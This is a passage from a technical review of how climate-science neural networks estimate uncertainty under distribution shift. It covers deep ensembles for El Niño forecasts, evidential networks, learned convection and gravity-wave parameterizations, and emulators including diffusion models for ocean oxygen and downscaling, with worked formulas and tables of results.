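| A does not occur | 1.62 | 0.50 | 1.06 | 0.98 | 0.08 |

The variance is 0.08 in both cases, although the ensemble's error is more than five times as large in the second. A forecaster can therefore use disagreement to calculate exactly how much averaging improves the Brier score, but not how large the remaining error is. If both networks gave A a probability of 90% and A did not occur, their disagreement would be zero, but the ensemble's score would be 1.62.

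In the El Niño forecasts also, the rise in disagreement did not match the rise in error. Under the later climate, disagreement rose by similar amounts whatever state the Pacific started in, but the forecasts got worse mainly when they started from La Niña. Disagreement grew most for forecasts a few months ahead, while the largest relative increases in error were for forecasts about five to ten months ahead.

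The study also found that averaging the networks became more valuable as the climate changed. Because of the identity, the larger gain in Brier score is the same finding as the rise in disagreement, so it is not additional evidence. The gain in negative log-likelihood also grew, as one would expect when the networks' probabilities spread out.

### Whether disagreement adds anything

Disagreement among an ensemble's networks is most useful if it adds information that the networks' own probabilities lack. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, found little evidence of this in ensembles that classify photographs. Disagreement was higher on shifted photographs, but so was the uncertainty of the individual networks. Familiar and shifted photographs with the same average single-network uncertainty produced nearly the same disagreement. The researchers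 also found that one larger network could provide much the same benefits as an ensemble.

In the long-range El Niño forecasts, by contrast, single-network uncertainty fell as disagreement between networks rose, so disagreement provided separate information. The difference may be due to the task. Most photographs have one clear answer, whereas the state of the Pacific a year or more ahead is largely random, so each network is already very uncertain before any shift. McAfee and Barnes warn that ignoring epistemic uncertainty can be particularly harmful in such problems, which are common in climate science. However, they compared their ensembles only with single networks of the same design. A larger network might have given better forecasts, although it still could not have provided a measure of disagreement.

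### When averaging makes forecasts too cautious

On familiar data, averaged over all 24 months, each ensemble made better forecasts than any of its 100 networks. But it was less well calibrated than almost all of them. Up to about three months ahead, its Brier score was also worse than the best single network's, even though the class it gave the highest probability was correct more often.

Averaging can make an ensemble underconfident when the individual networks are already well calibrated. Suppose each network assigns a 70% probability to its top class and is right 70% of the time. The ensemble's highest probability can't exceed 70%, and it is lower whenever the networks' top classes differ. If the ensemble is right 75% of the time, it is underconfident by at least five percentage points. In the 2019 comparison on damaged photographs, averaging usually improved calibration because the individual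 networks were overconfident.

McAfee and Barnes used temperature scaling to correct the problem. They fitted a separate T for each number of months ahead, using the five validation runs for 1850–1949. This brought the ensembles' calibration into line with that of the single networks and removed the ensembles' disadvantage at short range. Some of that disadvantage also disappeared in the experiment with separate ensembles for each range, so training on noisy long-range forecasts had apparently interfered with the short-range ones.

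The researchers show the effect of this correction only for 1850–1949. In the later climate, when the forecasts are less accurate, the correction could raise confidence in wrong forecasts, as a similar correction did with the chest X-rays.

### What the simulated Pacific leaves out

All 300 networks learned about El Niño from CESM2, which also supplied the test outcomes. If CESM2's El Niños are too strong or respond wrongly to warming, every network will learn the same mistake. Their disagreement therefore does not measure how far CESM2 is from the real ocean. *Position* (2025) argues more generally that bias is as central to epistemic uncertainty as variance, and that existing methods capture even the variance only partly.

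The Climate Prediction Center combines several forecasting models for its official outlook. Differences between those models can reveal some errors that networks trained on a single model can't.

Using these networks on the real Pacific would also require a different way to remove the warming, because there is only one real ocean, not 100 versions to average. The Climate Prediction Center's index subtracts the average temperature of the tropics. A network trained on data with the warming removed one way might face another shift when given data with it removed the other way.

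McAfee and Barnes acknowledge that disagreement would also miss a pure concept shift, in which warming changed only what follows from a given state of the ocean. Their comparisons of disagreement before and after the shift use averages over long periods. The comparisons show that disagreement can reveal a change of climate, but a forecaster would also want to know which individual forecasts are likely to fail.

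### Downscaling with the warming left in

An earlier experiment found a similar benefit from ensembles when the inputs did include the warming. In *Deep Ensembles to Improve Uncertainty Quantification of Statistical Downscaling Models*, González-Abad and Baño-Medina trained ten networks to turn coarse climate-model output into detailed daily temperatures for the western United States and the neighbouring ocean. A regional climate model supplied the detailed temperatures for both training and testing.

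Each network predicts a mean temperature μ_m and a standard deviation σ_m. The ensemble's variance is

σ² = average of σ_m² + variance of the μ_m.

If two networks predict 30 and 32 °C, each with a standard deviation of 1 °C, the ensemble's variance is 1 + 1 = 2, where the first term is the aleatoric part and the second is the disagreement between the networks. The ensemble's 95% interval runs from 28.2 to 33.8 °C, while the first network's runs only from 28 to 32 °C. A day that reaches 33 °C falls outside the first network's interval but inside the ensemble's.

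The ensemble helped most on summer days. Compared with a single network, it improved the share of temperatures inside the 95% interval by an average of 4% in 2006–2040 and 11% in 2071–2100. Its typical error was almost the same as the single network's in the first period and about 0.1 °C smaller in the last. Five or six networks gave most of the gain in coverage. The ensemble brought no benefit in some parts of the North Pacific.

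The growing improvement suggests that the networks disagreed more as the climate warmed, although the researchers didn't report disagreement separately. They also say that the ensemble avoided a single network's tendency to predict summer temperatures that were too low, and they illustrate this with one location in 2100. But the ensemble's mean is the average of its networks' means, so it can't remove an error that they all share. The network chosen for comparison may have predicted lower temperatures than most of the others at that location.

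### Evidential networks as a cheaper alternative

Training 100 networks and running them all for every forecast takes a lot of computation. A single evidential network is designed to estimate both kinds of uncertainty. *Evidential Deep Learning* (Schreck, Gagne and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach on weather data.

For a choice between K answers, an evidential network outputs an amount of evidence e_k for each one, which can be zero but not negative. The probabilities and the overall uncertainty u are

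p_k = (e_k + 1) / S and u = K / S, where S = Σ_k (e_k + 1).

Suppose the possible answers are rain, snow, sleet and freezing rain. With no evidence, S is 4, each answer gets 25% and u is 1. With 36 units of evidence for snow, S is 40, the probability of snow is 92.5% and u is 0.1. If the 36 units are divided equally between rain and snow, each gets 47.5%, but u is still 0.1. The network can therefore distinguish a familiar case with evenly split evidence from one for which it has no evidence.

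Schreck and colleagues trained such a network on weather-model data and public reports of winter precipitation, then tested it on reports from after July 2020. Its probabilities were about as reliable as an ordinary network's. Discarding the most uncertain forecasts improved its Brier score for rain and snow, and Monte Carlo dropout gave very similar results.

Predicting numbers was harder. To estimate wind friction and heat flows at the ground, the researchers needed a separate network for each quantity and had to carefully tune a weight in the training loss. A small change in this weight could change which of the two heat flows appeared more uncertain. Even after tuning, the networks sometimes gave unrealistic uncertainties.

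The researchers also expect evidential networks to give uncertainties that are too small under distribution shift, because the method needs data to tune its uncertainty and those data come from the old conditions. Their tests didn't include a shift to a warmer climate, so they can't show whether an evidential network would have detected the changes in the El Niño study.

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, identified a deeper problem. For several common versions of the method, they proved that with unlimited data an ideal network would reach

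e_k = P(y = k|x) / λ,

where λ is the tuning weight in the loss. The total evidence is therefore 1/λ, however many examples the network has seen. With four answers and λ = 0.01, S is 104 and u is 0.04. With λ = 0.1, u is 0.29. The user's choice of λ, not the amount of data, determines the epistemic estimate for familiar inputs. The aleatoric estimate also depends on λ, although randomness in the weather obviously doesn't. The loss in the precipitation study belongs to the same family, but its ideal solution has no such simple formula.

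When Shen and colleagues trained evidential networks on increasing numbers of photographs, accuracy improved but the epistemic estimate stayed almost constant. In the El Niño ensembles, by contrast, disagreement fell as the training period got longer. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) examines a related difficulty with learning epistemic uncertainty by minimising a loss. Observed outcomes can show whether a 70% forecast comes true 70% of the time, but not how unsure a network should be about the 70% itself.

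Evidential networks can still be useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs, which Shen and colleagues argue is what they really do. Their remedy is to train many networks on different random parts of the data, then train one evidential network to reproduce the spread of those networks' predictions. In their tests, this worked better than the usual evidential methods at detecting unfamiliar photographs and finding errors. It saves computation when making predictions but not in training. McAfee and Barnes caution that single networks trained to imitate an ensemble have struggled to reproduce the rise in epistemic uncertainty as inputs move away from the training data. That rise was the most useful signal in their warming experiment.

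## Neural networks inside climate models

A neural network inside a climate model, called a learned parameterization, replaces the model's formulas for one small-scale process, such as the growth of storm clouds. Its output helps determine its own next input, unlike that of an El Niño network, which makes each forecast once from simulated or observed conditions.

### How errors build up

*Improvement of a neural network convection scheme by including triggering* (Germain, Balogh and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network that replaces most of the formulas for deep convection, the rising air in tall storm clouds, in the global atmosphere model ARP-GEM. ARP-GEM divides the atmosphere into columns about 55 km wide. Every 15 minutes of simulated time, the network receives each column's temperature, humidity and vertical wind at 50 heights, and four other numbers, such as the surface pressure.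 It returns the rates at which convection heats and moistens the air at 42 heights. The climate model adds these rates to the effects of radiation, turbulence and other processes to calculate the weather 15 minutes later, which becomes the network's next input. A five-year simulation repeats this about 175,000 times.

Small errors can therefore add up. Suppose the network makes the air 0.01 °C too warm at every step. The total error e then follows

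e_next = a × e + 0.01,

where a depends on how the rest of the climate model responds. If a is 1, the errors simply add up and reach almost 1 °C after a day, or 96 steps. If other processes remove 5% of the existing error at each step, a is 0.95 and the error never exceeds 0.2 °C. But if the extra warmth makes the existing error grow by 5% at each step, a is 1.05 and the error reaches 21 °C after a day. A real simulation would probably have crashed by then.

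Growing errors also push the network's inputs away from its training data, so the network helps cause a covariate shift even if the climate hasn't changed.

### Offline and online tests

In an offline test, researchers run the network by itself on stored inputs and compare each output with the stored answer, so a mistake has no effect on the next input. In an online test, the network runs inside the climate model. The simulated weather soon differs from the weather in the reference simulation, so researchers usually compare averages over months or years, such as maps of mean rainfall. Offline tests can show whether a network's uncertainty is higher when its error is larger, but only online tests can show how the errors affect the simulated climate.

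The best network offline isn't always the best online. In ARP-GEM, the conventional formulas produce no deep convection in about 90% of columns, but an earlier version of the network produced some in many of them. Germain and colleagues added a second network that estimates the probability of convection, and set the heating and moistening rates to zero whenever this probability is below 50%. The version without this switch had the lowest average error per column offline, but online it produced too much high cloud, which trapped heat that should have escaped to space. The switch removed most of this error. One offline sign of the problem was that the average convection at each latitude was much too strong without the switch.

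### Gravity waves in a warmer climate

Gravity waves are ripples that spread through the air when wind crosses mountains, storm clouds push air upwards or a weather front sharpens. Higher up, they usually slow the wind, an effect called drag. Most are too small for a climate model's grid to capture. In *Data Imbalance, Uncertainty Quantification, and Generalization via Transfer Learning in Data-driven Parameterizations*, Sun, Pahlavan and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks to copy the formulas that estimate this drag in WACCM, a climate model that extends high into the atmosphere.

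They trained the networks on six years of a ten-year simulation with pre-industrial greenhouse gases and kept two other years for testing. For the shifted test, they used a ten-year simulation with four times as much carbon dioxide and sea surfaces 4 °C warmer. The drag formulas are the same in both simulations, so this is a pure covariate shift, and the formulas give the correct answer for every input.

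The researchers compared three ways of estimating uncertainty for waves from convection and from fronts. The first is a Bayesian network fitted by variational inference. The second is Monte Carlo dropout with 10% of the units in every hidden layer switched off. The third, a variational autoencoder, compresses the input into a short list of numbers, adds random noise to them and predicts the drag from the result. The researchers ran each network 1,000 times on every input and measured the spread of its predictions.

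The table shows results for the familiar climate. R² is the share of the variation in drag that the average prediction explains, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the mean.

| | R², convection | Spread-skill ratio, convection | R², fronts | Spread-skill ratio, fronts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
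| Variational autoencoder | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.69 |

All the spread-skill ratios are below 1, so the networks were overconfident even on data similar to their training data. But across 60,000 columns of air, predictions with a larger spread usually had larger errors, and the researchers suggest that a user could set a limit on the spread and reject predictions above it.

A limit on spread chosen in the old climate would still have worked in the warmer climate for waves from fronts, because a given spread from the Bayesian and dropout networks came with about the same error as before. For waves from convection, the same spread came with much larger errors, and the researchers call these two networks "confidently wrong". For these waves, the limit would have let through predictions with larger errors than the user had agreed to accept.

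The variational autoencoder did better on convection. Its spread increased considerably in the warmer climate, and its error at a given spread rose less than with the other two methods. This is promising, but the evidence is limited because the researchers tested only one warmer climate and present the comparison as plots without summary numbers. They also note that different settings might have narrowed the gaps between the methods.

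The uncertainty estimates held up for waves from fronts, where they were needed least because a plain network's R² fell only from 0.97 to 0.95 in the warmer climate. For waves from convection, the plain network's R² fell from 0.93 to 0.79, and for the strongest 0.1% of these waves it fell from 0.72 to 0.36.

The researchers traced the difference to one input, the heat that storm clouds release. For each input, they measured the average distance from the training mean among values more than three standard deviations away. In the warmer climate, this distance was 3.62 times as large for the heating, but at most 1.19 times as large for wind and temperature, the other main inputs for convection. Simply comparing the inputs would therefore have revealed the shift without an uncertainty estimate. The distance alone doesn't indicate how much harm a shift does, though. Among the inputs for fronts,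 the distance for temperature rose by half, but accuracy hardly changed.

All these tests were offline, so they don't show how errors in the drag would affect the simulated winds. In WACCM, warming strengthens the drag from convection, which shortens the cycle in which winds high above the equator reverse direction. Sun and colleagues think the network is unlikely to reproduce this change, because it misses much of the increase in strong waves. To see how much the network's uncertainty about the drag affects the winds, researchers could run the whole climate model many times, each time with different weights drawn from the Bayesian network, and compare the runs.

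### Retraining one layer

Sun and colleagues then retrained a single layer of the plain network on one month of the warmer simulation, about 1% as much data as the original training used. R² for waves from convection rose from 0.79 to 0.91, close to its value in the old climate. For the strongest waves, R² rose only from 0.36 to 0.51, probably because one month contains few of them. Giving rare, strong waves more weight in the retraining raised it to 0.68.

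In the gravity-wave study, retraining the first hidden layer worked best, and retraining the last one brought little improvement. In the eye-screening study with a foundation model, training a new final layer on local photographs was enough to make referral useful again. The studies differ too much for a direct comparison, but the gravity-wave result makes sense for a shift in the inputs, since the first hidden layer processes them directly.

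The month of warm-climate data was easy to obtain because WACCM's own formulas produced the target outputs. A network that learns from detailed simulations of real waves would need a detailed simulation of a warmer climate, which takes far more computation. The researchers also report only accuracy after retraining, so it's unclear whether the spread became a reliable guide to the error again.

### Too little spread from dropout

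Storm clouds are harder to predict than the waves they produce, because the same large-scale conditions can lead to different storms. Behrens, Beucler and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating Atmospheric Processes in Earth System Models and Quantifying Uncertainties*, trained networks to predict the combined effect of storms on each grid cell of a climate model. The training data came from a version of the model CESM2 that runs a small storm simulation inside every cell, which is more realistic than the usual formulas but takes much more computation.

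The researchers applied dropout just before the output layer, switching off only 1% of the connections there. Raising this to 5% made the predictions significantly less accurate, but 1% gave far too little spread. The researchers drew seven predictions for each case. If the spread were right, the true value would be equally likely to rank in any of eight positions among the seven predictions. Two of those positions are outside the predicted range, so the true value would fall there about 25% of the time. With dropout, most true values fell outside the range.

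Sun and colleagues used much heavier dropout and got a more suitable spread, but lost some accuracy. For waves from convection, their plain network had an R² of 0.93, compared with 0.86 for the dropout network. The dropout rate changes both the predictions and the spread, so a user can't adjust them separately.

Behrens and colleagues compared dropout with two other methods. The first adds noise inside a network that compresses its input, much like the variational autoencoder for gravity waves. With a well-chosen amount of noise, its spread matched its errors better than the other methods' did, but its predictions became less accurate. The second is an ensemble of seven networks with different settings, such as the number of layers, which makes them more varied than the members of an ordinary deep ensemble. This ensemble had the best continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which rewards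 both accuracy and a suitable spread.

These comparisons used training data from 2013 and test data from 2015, both from the same simulation. They show which method estimates uncertainty well in a climate similar to the training data, but not whether any of the methods would detect a warmer climate.

### When the worst network runs longest

When Behrens and colleagues ran the ensemble online in CESM2, using all its outputs, the simulation became unstable within a few days. Simulations with single networks became unstable within a few time steps. The main cause was a feedback high above the tropics, where growing ice clouds led the networks to predict unrealistic amounts of radiation at the ground.

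The researchers then let the original storm simulations calculate changes in cloud water and ice, and used the networks for everything else. This saved no computation, because the storm simulations still had to run. The ensemble ran for about five months this way. It simulated heavy rainfall more realistically than CESM2's conventional formulas did, but its temperatures over Antarctica and in the stratosphere were off by up to 20 °C. Runs that started in other months became unstable within the first month.

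In the same setup, six of the seven individual networks crashed within five days. The seventh ran for more than eight months, longer than the ensemble, although it had the largest errors. It predicted near-average conditions everywhere, including constant drizzle. Such a network reacts little to its inputs, which may have kept errors from growing. Without it, the ensemble's simulations also became unstable.

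The ensemble's stability thus depended partly on its worst member, and neither accuracy nor a suitable spread in offline tests was enough to predict whether it would be stable. The researchers ran two versions of the ensemble in CESM2. One gave the climate model the average of all seven networks, and the other gave it the average of five, drawn at random for each grid cell and time step. In the second version, disagreement among the networks added some randomness to the simulation, but neither version gave the networks' output less weight where they disagreed.

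### Falling back on the old formulas

A climate model can instead use its conventional formulas when the network is uncertain, much as a hospital's referral rule sends uncertain scans to a doctor. Heuer, Beucler and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Training Data*, built such a system for convection. They trained a network on simulations from one climate model, E3SM, and ran it inside another, ICON. This is a distribution shift because the two models simulate somewhat different atmospheres.

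One set of the network's outputs predicts the effects of convection, such as heating and rain, and a second set predicts the size of the errors in those predictions. The actual errors are known during training because the true answers are available. Training penalises any difference between the predicted and actual errors, so the network learns to predict large errors in conditions where it often makes them.

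The mixing works in three steps:

1. The researchers record the predicted errors on E3SM data that they held back from training.
2. In ICON, they find the rank q of each new predicted error among the recorded ones. A rank of 0 means the smallest predicted error and 100 the largest.
3. They choose two limits, p₀ and p₁. Below p₀ ICON uses only the network, and above p₁ it uses only the conventional formulas. In between, the network's weight is

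λ = 1 − (q − p₀) / (p₁ − p₀).

With limits of 10 and 60, a predicted error at rank 35 gives the network a weight of 0.5. If the network predicts that convection heats the air by 6 °C a day and the conventional formulas give 4 °C, ICON uses 5 °C a day.

The researchers tested 181 schemes with different limits and training settings in simulations of the year 2010. The table gives the typical error in average rainfall at each latitude, in millimetres per day, for the scheme they selected, the conventional formulas and a network used alone.

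| | One year (2010) | Twenty years (1979–1998) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional formulas | 0.491 | 0.382 |
| Network alone | 0.600 | 0.459 |
| Mixed, limits 10 and 60 | 0.387 | 0.380 |

In 2010, mixing reduced the rainfall error by 21% compared with the conventional formulas. But the researchers chose the limits of 10 and 60 because they gave the lowest rainfall error that year, so the result looks better than it would in a test on new data. Over 20 years, the improvement was only 0.5%. Limits of 10 and 80 did slightly better, with an error of 0.375.

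The conventional formulas also had an advantage, because ICON's developers had tuned the rest of the model to work with them. The mixed scheme had a smaller average bias in temperature near the ground over the 20 years (0.26 °C too cold, against 0.5 °C too warm with the conventional formulas), but it did worse on some other measures.

The comparison with the network alone doesn't isolate the effect of mixing either, because only the network in the mixed scheme was trained with an extra penalty for creating or destroying energy, water or momentum. Mixing also wasn't enough to keep ICON stable. The original schemes failed after 1.5 to 3 years, and the 20-year simulations became possible only after the researchers retrained the networks with random noise added to their inputs.

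### Higher confidence in an unfamiliar model

The scheme can protect a simulation only if the predicted errors rise in unfamiliar conditions. With limits of 10 and 60, the average weight on the E3SM data used to set the ranks is 35%, because the 10% of cases with the smallest predicted errors get a weight of 1, the 40% with the largest get 0 and the rest average 0.5. In ICON, the average weight was about 67%, so the network predicted smaller errors in the unfamiliar climate model than in the one that supplied its training data.

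The higher confidence may be partly justified, because the network is more confident in dry, stable air, where there is little convection to predict, and ICON may simulate such air more often. But it may also be false. Like the El Niño networks' aleatoric estimate, the predicted errors are learned only from familiar data, so they won't necessarily rise in unfamiliar conditions. The ranks are also fixed in advance, like the limits in the thyroid study, though the thyroid rule became more cautious on images from another hospital, while the rule based on ranks became less cautious in ICON.

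Heuer and colleagues take the gap between 35% and 67% as a sign of a considerable distribution shift. After seeing the rainfall in the 20-year simulations, they also suggest that the network's confidence may be too high outside its training data. Checking this directly would require knowing the true effects of convection in ICON, which the conventional formulas only approximate.

The researchers describe the scheme as a safeguard for a warmer climate, where the network's weight may fall and the conventional formulas would take over. Their simulations cover only 1979–1998 and 2010, so they don't test the scheme in a warmer climate. The only shift they measured was the move to ICON, which raised the network's weight. They acknowledge that a separate method for detecting unfamiliar inputs might be more reliable outside the training data, but they chose predicted errors because they are easier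 to implement. The gravity-wave study's comparison of heating in the two climates supports checking the inputs separately.

### Making a warmer climate look familiar

Another approach is to reduce the shift, for example by choosing inputs that change less with warming. Warmer air can hold more water vapour. At 80% relative humidity, a kilogram of air near sea level contains about 21 grams of vapour at 30 °C and about 27 grams at 34 °C. A network given the absolute amount may therefore receive values beyond its training data, while one given relative humidity still receives 80%.

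Following earlier work by Tom Beucler and others, Germain and colleagues trained two versions of their convection network on data from the present climate, one using each kind of humidity. They then ran both for five years inside ARP-GEM with sea surfaces 4 °C warmer. The reference was a simulation of the same warmer climate with the conventional formulas. Both versions remained stable.

With absolute humidity as an input, the typical error in the rainfall map rose from 0.65 mm per day in the present climate to 0.98 in the warmer one. With relative humidity instead, the error in the warmer climate was 0.85. The error in heat escaping to space also fell, from 4.98 to 3.72 watts per square metre, but the error in reflected and absorbed sunlight grew, possibly because the simulation contained too much liquid cloud water. Using relative humidity removed only part of the problem, and temperature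 and other inputs still change with the climate.

The researchers also trained a network on the warmer climate. It worked well there, and it was more accurate in the present climate than the present-day network was in the warmer one. A warmer world still has cool regions, and its middle latitudes contain air similar to today's tropics. Training data from a warmer climate therefore include many present-day conditions, while present-day data lack the hottest conditions of the future. A network used for projections could be trained on a simulation warmer than any climate in which it will run, although it would still reproduce any errors in that simulation.

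Germain and colleagues did not estimate the uncertainty of the heating and moistening rates. Their second network outputs a probability of convection, but they used it only as a switch and didn't report whether it becomes less certain with warming. Using relative humidity could even make an uncertainty estimate less sensitive to a warmer climate, because it brings the inputs closer to the training data. Disagreement among several networks might then rise less, even though the rainfall error with relative humidity was still about 30% larger than the present-day error with absolute humidity.

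## Emulators that stand in for climate models

A climate emulator replaces a whole climate model or its entire atmosphere, so a simulation usually has no conventional formulas to fall back on when the network is uncertain. Researchers want emulators largely for climates that nobody has observed, yet Stanley-Clamp and colleagues argue that "a vast proportion" of emulator research includes no test on shifted data. Their citations support a milder claim, since they name ten works without such a test and fourteen with one. Their criticism of the fourteen is more convincing, as these works typically tried three or fewer scenarios and several made the unrealistic assumption that the whole ocean surface warms by the same amount.

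### Errors in an unfamiliar season

Stanley-Clamp and colleagues use the word "emulator" broadly, and their largest test covers networks that run inside a climate model. They took ClimSim, a public data set from a ten-year simulation of an unchanging climate, and divided it into four regions and four seasons. They trained each network on one season and tested it on the other three. They compared seven designs: the five best entries in an online competition, an earlier leading design and a simple network with one hidden layer. They trained each design from three random starts for every region and season, which gave 336 networks and 1,008 tests.

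A network trained on winter data may do badly in summer only because summer storms are harder to predict. The researchers therefore divided its error on summer data by the error of a network trained on summer data. If the two errors are 3 and 2, the relative error is 1.5, and the extra 50% is due to the shift. They measured the size of each shift with the energy distance,

ED = 2 × E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|,

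where X and X′ are random cases from one season, Y and Y′ are random cases from the other, and E is the average. The distance is zero only if both seasons have the same distribution.

Relative error tended to grow with distance for all seven designs, with correlations from 0.34 to 0.54 (0.53 for the competition winner and 0.48 for the simple network). These correlations measure how consistently error grows with distance, not how fast. Even at 0.54, distance accounts for less than a third of the variation in the logarithm of relative error.

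Some of the exceptions have a clear cause. Networks trained on winter data predicted the heat radiation reaching the ground better in spring than in autumn. Spring differed more from winter overall, but it was closer in air temperature and humidity, which largely control this radiation. Networks trained on autumn data predicted some cloud changes in summer better than networks trained on summer data did, because the autumn values covered most of the summer range. A single distance over all inputs can therefore overstate or understate how much a shift worsens a particular prediction.

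The researchers conclude that no current emulator has learned the physics well enough to generalise beyond its training data. This conclusion goes further than their evidence, which covers only seven emulator designs, one simulation and offline tests.

The researchers also tried to reduce the loss of accuracy between seasons when predicting sunlight and heat radiation at the ground. A set of physical formulas with 38 adjustable numbers lost the least accuracy, but it was less accurate than the networks in the season used for fitting. The researchers then trained four small networks, one for each combination of clear or cloudy sky and sunlight or heat radiation, and gave each only the relevant inputs. The four networks lost less accuracy in new seasons than ordinary networks did, and they were more accurate than the formulas in the season used for fitting.

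All these tests measure the emulators' errors, not their uncertainty estimates. Larger errors would do less harm if an emulator's uncertainty range widened as its errors grew, but the range can include only the kinds of uncertainty present in the training data.

### What an emulator's spread can represent

Climate projections are uncertain for three main reasons. The first is natural variability. Two runs of one climate model with the same greenhouse gases have their El Niños and hot summers in different years. Second, future emissions are uncertain because they depend on human decisions. Third, climate models respond differently to the same emissions. When carbon dioxide doubles, the most sensitive of the three models in Watson-Parris and colleagues' benchmark warms by about 2.9 °C more than the least sensitive.

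An emulator trained on many runs of the least sensitive of these models can learn that model's natural variability. But the spread of the emulator's predictions will not include the 2.9 °C difference, because that difference does not appear in the training data. As with the El Niño networks, a deep ensemble doesn't solve this.

If the emissions path is an input, the spread of the emulator's predictions also excludes uncertainty about which path emissions will follow. Users usually want this, because a planner comparing two policies needs a separate range for each.

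Training an emulator on several climate models can make the spread of its predictions reflect how those models differ, but not how other climate models differ from them. Researchers can test whether this is enough by leaving one climate model out of the training data and treating its output as the truth.

### Oxygen in a climate model left out of training

The ocean has lost more than 2% of its dissolved oxygen since 1960, and climate models give different projections of how much more it will lose. Many climate models provide no oxygen data. In *Multi-model ocean oxygen fields predicted by conditional diffusion models*, Vogt and Zanna (2026) trained a network to generate oxygen maps from maps of temperature and salinity in the top 2,000 metres of the ocean.

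Their network is a diffusion model. During training, the researchers add random noise to oxygen maps from climate models, and the network learns to remove it. To make a prediction, the network starts with pure noise and turns it step by step into a plausible map that fits the given temperature and salinity. The spread across 50 such maps is the uncertainty estimate.

The training data came from 14 climate models, in simulations where carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year. The researchers trained on years 1–80 and 100–150 and tested on years 81–100. For the leave-one-model-out test, they excluded each climate model in turn and trained a new network on the output of the other 13. They then gave the network the excluded model's temperature and salinity and compared the network's oxygen maps with the excluded model's own.

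The network's average error in estimating oxygen was 2.6% for climate models in the training data. The error was at most 3.5% under a different carbon dioxide scenario, such as a sudden quadrupling, but 20.4% for a climate model outside the training data. In that last test, a map of average oxygen that didn't use temperature or salinity had an error of 25.5%, so the network did only slightly better than a method with no inputs.

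One reason is that different climate models can give different oxygen levels for the same temperature and salinity. Two Canadian models in the data have identical physics but different ocean biology, so a network given only temperature and salinity can't predict oxygen correctly for both. Moving to a new climate model therefore includes a concept shift. When the researchers added dissolved carbon as an input, errors for familiar climate models fell sharply. But the climate models without oxygen data generally lack carbon data as well, so this doesn't help where the network is most needed.

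### Widening the spread

In the leave-one-model-out test, the network's 96% intervals contained the true oxygen value only 21% of the time. Vogt and Zanna corrected this by inflating the spread. At each point on the map, they calculated

α = √(average squared error / average squared spread),

where both averages run over the climate models. They then smoothed the factor across the map and moved every sample α times as far from the mean:

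corrected sample = mean + α × (sample − mean).

Suppose the samples for each of four climate models have a spread of 1 unit, and their means miss the true oxygen level by 5, 7, 7 and 19 units. The average squared error is 121, so α is 11. The correction increases every spread to 11, so the average squared spread equals the average squared error and the overall ratio of spread to error is exactly 1. But the corrected spread is more than twice the error for the first climate model and only 0.58 times the error for the last.

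The result is worse if the last climate model is new, because its error then cannot be used to calculate α. The other three models give an α of only 6.4, so the spread is about a third of the error. If the first climate model is new instead, α is 12.4 and the spread is about two and a half times the error.

Vogt and Zanna tested their correction in this stricter way, leaving out each climate model in turn and calculating its α from the others. The median α was about 12. The correction raised coverage of the 96% interval from 21% to 87% and improved the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) for 11 of the 14 climate models. The ratio of spread to error averaged 1.0 but ranged from 0.2 to 2.7 across individual climate models, so they warn against reading the corrected spread as the uncertainty for any one climate model.

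Inflation has the same limitation as temperature scaling. It makes the spread larger everywhere but adds no information about which climate models the network will get wrong. One factor could have corrected the spread for every climate model if the raw spread had been proportional to the error, but the wide range of ratios suggests that it was not.

The researchers then used the network to generate oxygen maps for 45 climate models, most of which have no oxygen data. In the low-oxygen zone of the eastern tropical Pacific, the larger group's average oxygen level was up to 50% higher than that of the original 14, and closer to observations. Errors for unfamiliar climate models were also largest in this zone, at up to about 50%. Vogt and Zanna argue that the increase is still meaningful because the errors were positive for some climate models and negative for others, so they largely cancelled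 out. In the quarter of the zone with the largest increases, the average signed error could explain only 8% of the change. This supports the average over many climate models, but doesn't make the map for any single one reliable.

### Too little spread in fine detail

Emulators trained on past weather usually learn from ERA5, a reconstruction that combines observations with a weather model. ERA5 contains only one history, so the spread of their predictions can't include differences between climate models.

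Guan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *High-Resolution Downscaling of a Lightweight Climate Emulator Using Diffusion-Based Super-Resolution*, added detail to the output of LUCIE, an emulator with a grid spacing of about 300 km. They trained two diffusion models on ERA5 data from 2000–2009 to produce maps with a grid spacing of about 28 km. The conditional model learned from pairs of coarse and fine maps. The guided model learned only from fine maps, and the researchers steered its samples towards the coarse map at prediction time. The table shows spread-skill ratios for 2010–2018.

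| | Temperature | East–west wind | North–south wind | Precipitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional, ERA5 input | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Guided, ERA5 input | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| Conditional, LUCIE input | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Guided, LUCIE input | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.42 |

Every ratio is below 1, and Guan and colleagues state that neither model is well calibrated. The spread was too small even with coarse ERA5 maps, the kind of input the conditional model was trained on, so a shift isn't the only cause. With LUCIE's maps, five of the eight ratios fell further. Each sample starts from the same LUCIE map, so an error in that map affects all of them and adds nothing to the spread.

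The scores for the two kinds of input may not be directly comparable, though. For wind, the CRPS was better with LUCIE's imperfect maps than with ERA5's, which is surprising if the researchers scored both the same way. LUCIE runs freely and doesn't reproduce the weather of particular days, so they may have scored its maps on long-term averages.

The guided model's spread also depends on how strongly the coarse map is set to constrain each sample, since a stronger constraint makes the samples more alike. The researchers didn't test a range of settings, so a better one might widen the spread. They also couldn't use LUCIE to test either model in a warmer climate, because LUCIE currently simulates only a stationary climate.

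### Calibrated for days but not for years

*Stochastic Climate Emulation at Reduced Cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (McGibbon, Arcomano and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results with an emulator of the atmosphere. ACE2.5 simulates the weather one day at a time, given the sea-surface temperature, sea ice and carbon dioxide level. It receives new random noise at each step, so repeated runs differ. The researchers trained it with the CRPS and a similar score for patterns of different sizes.

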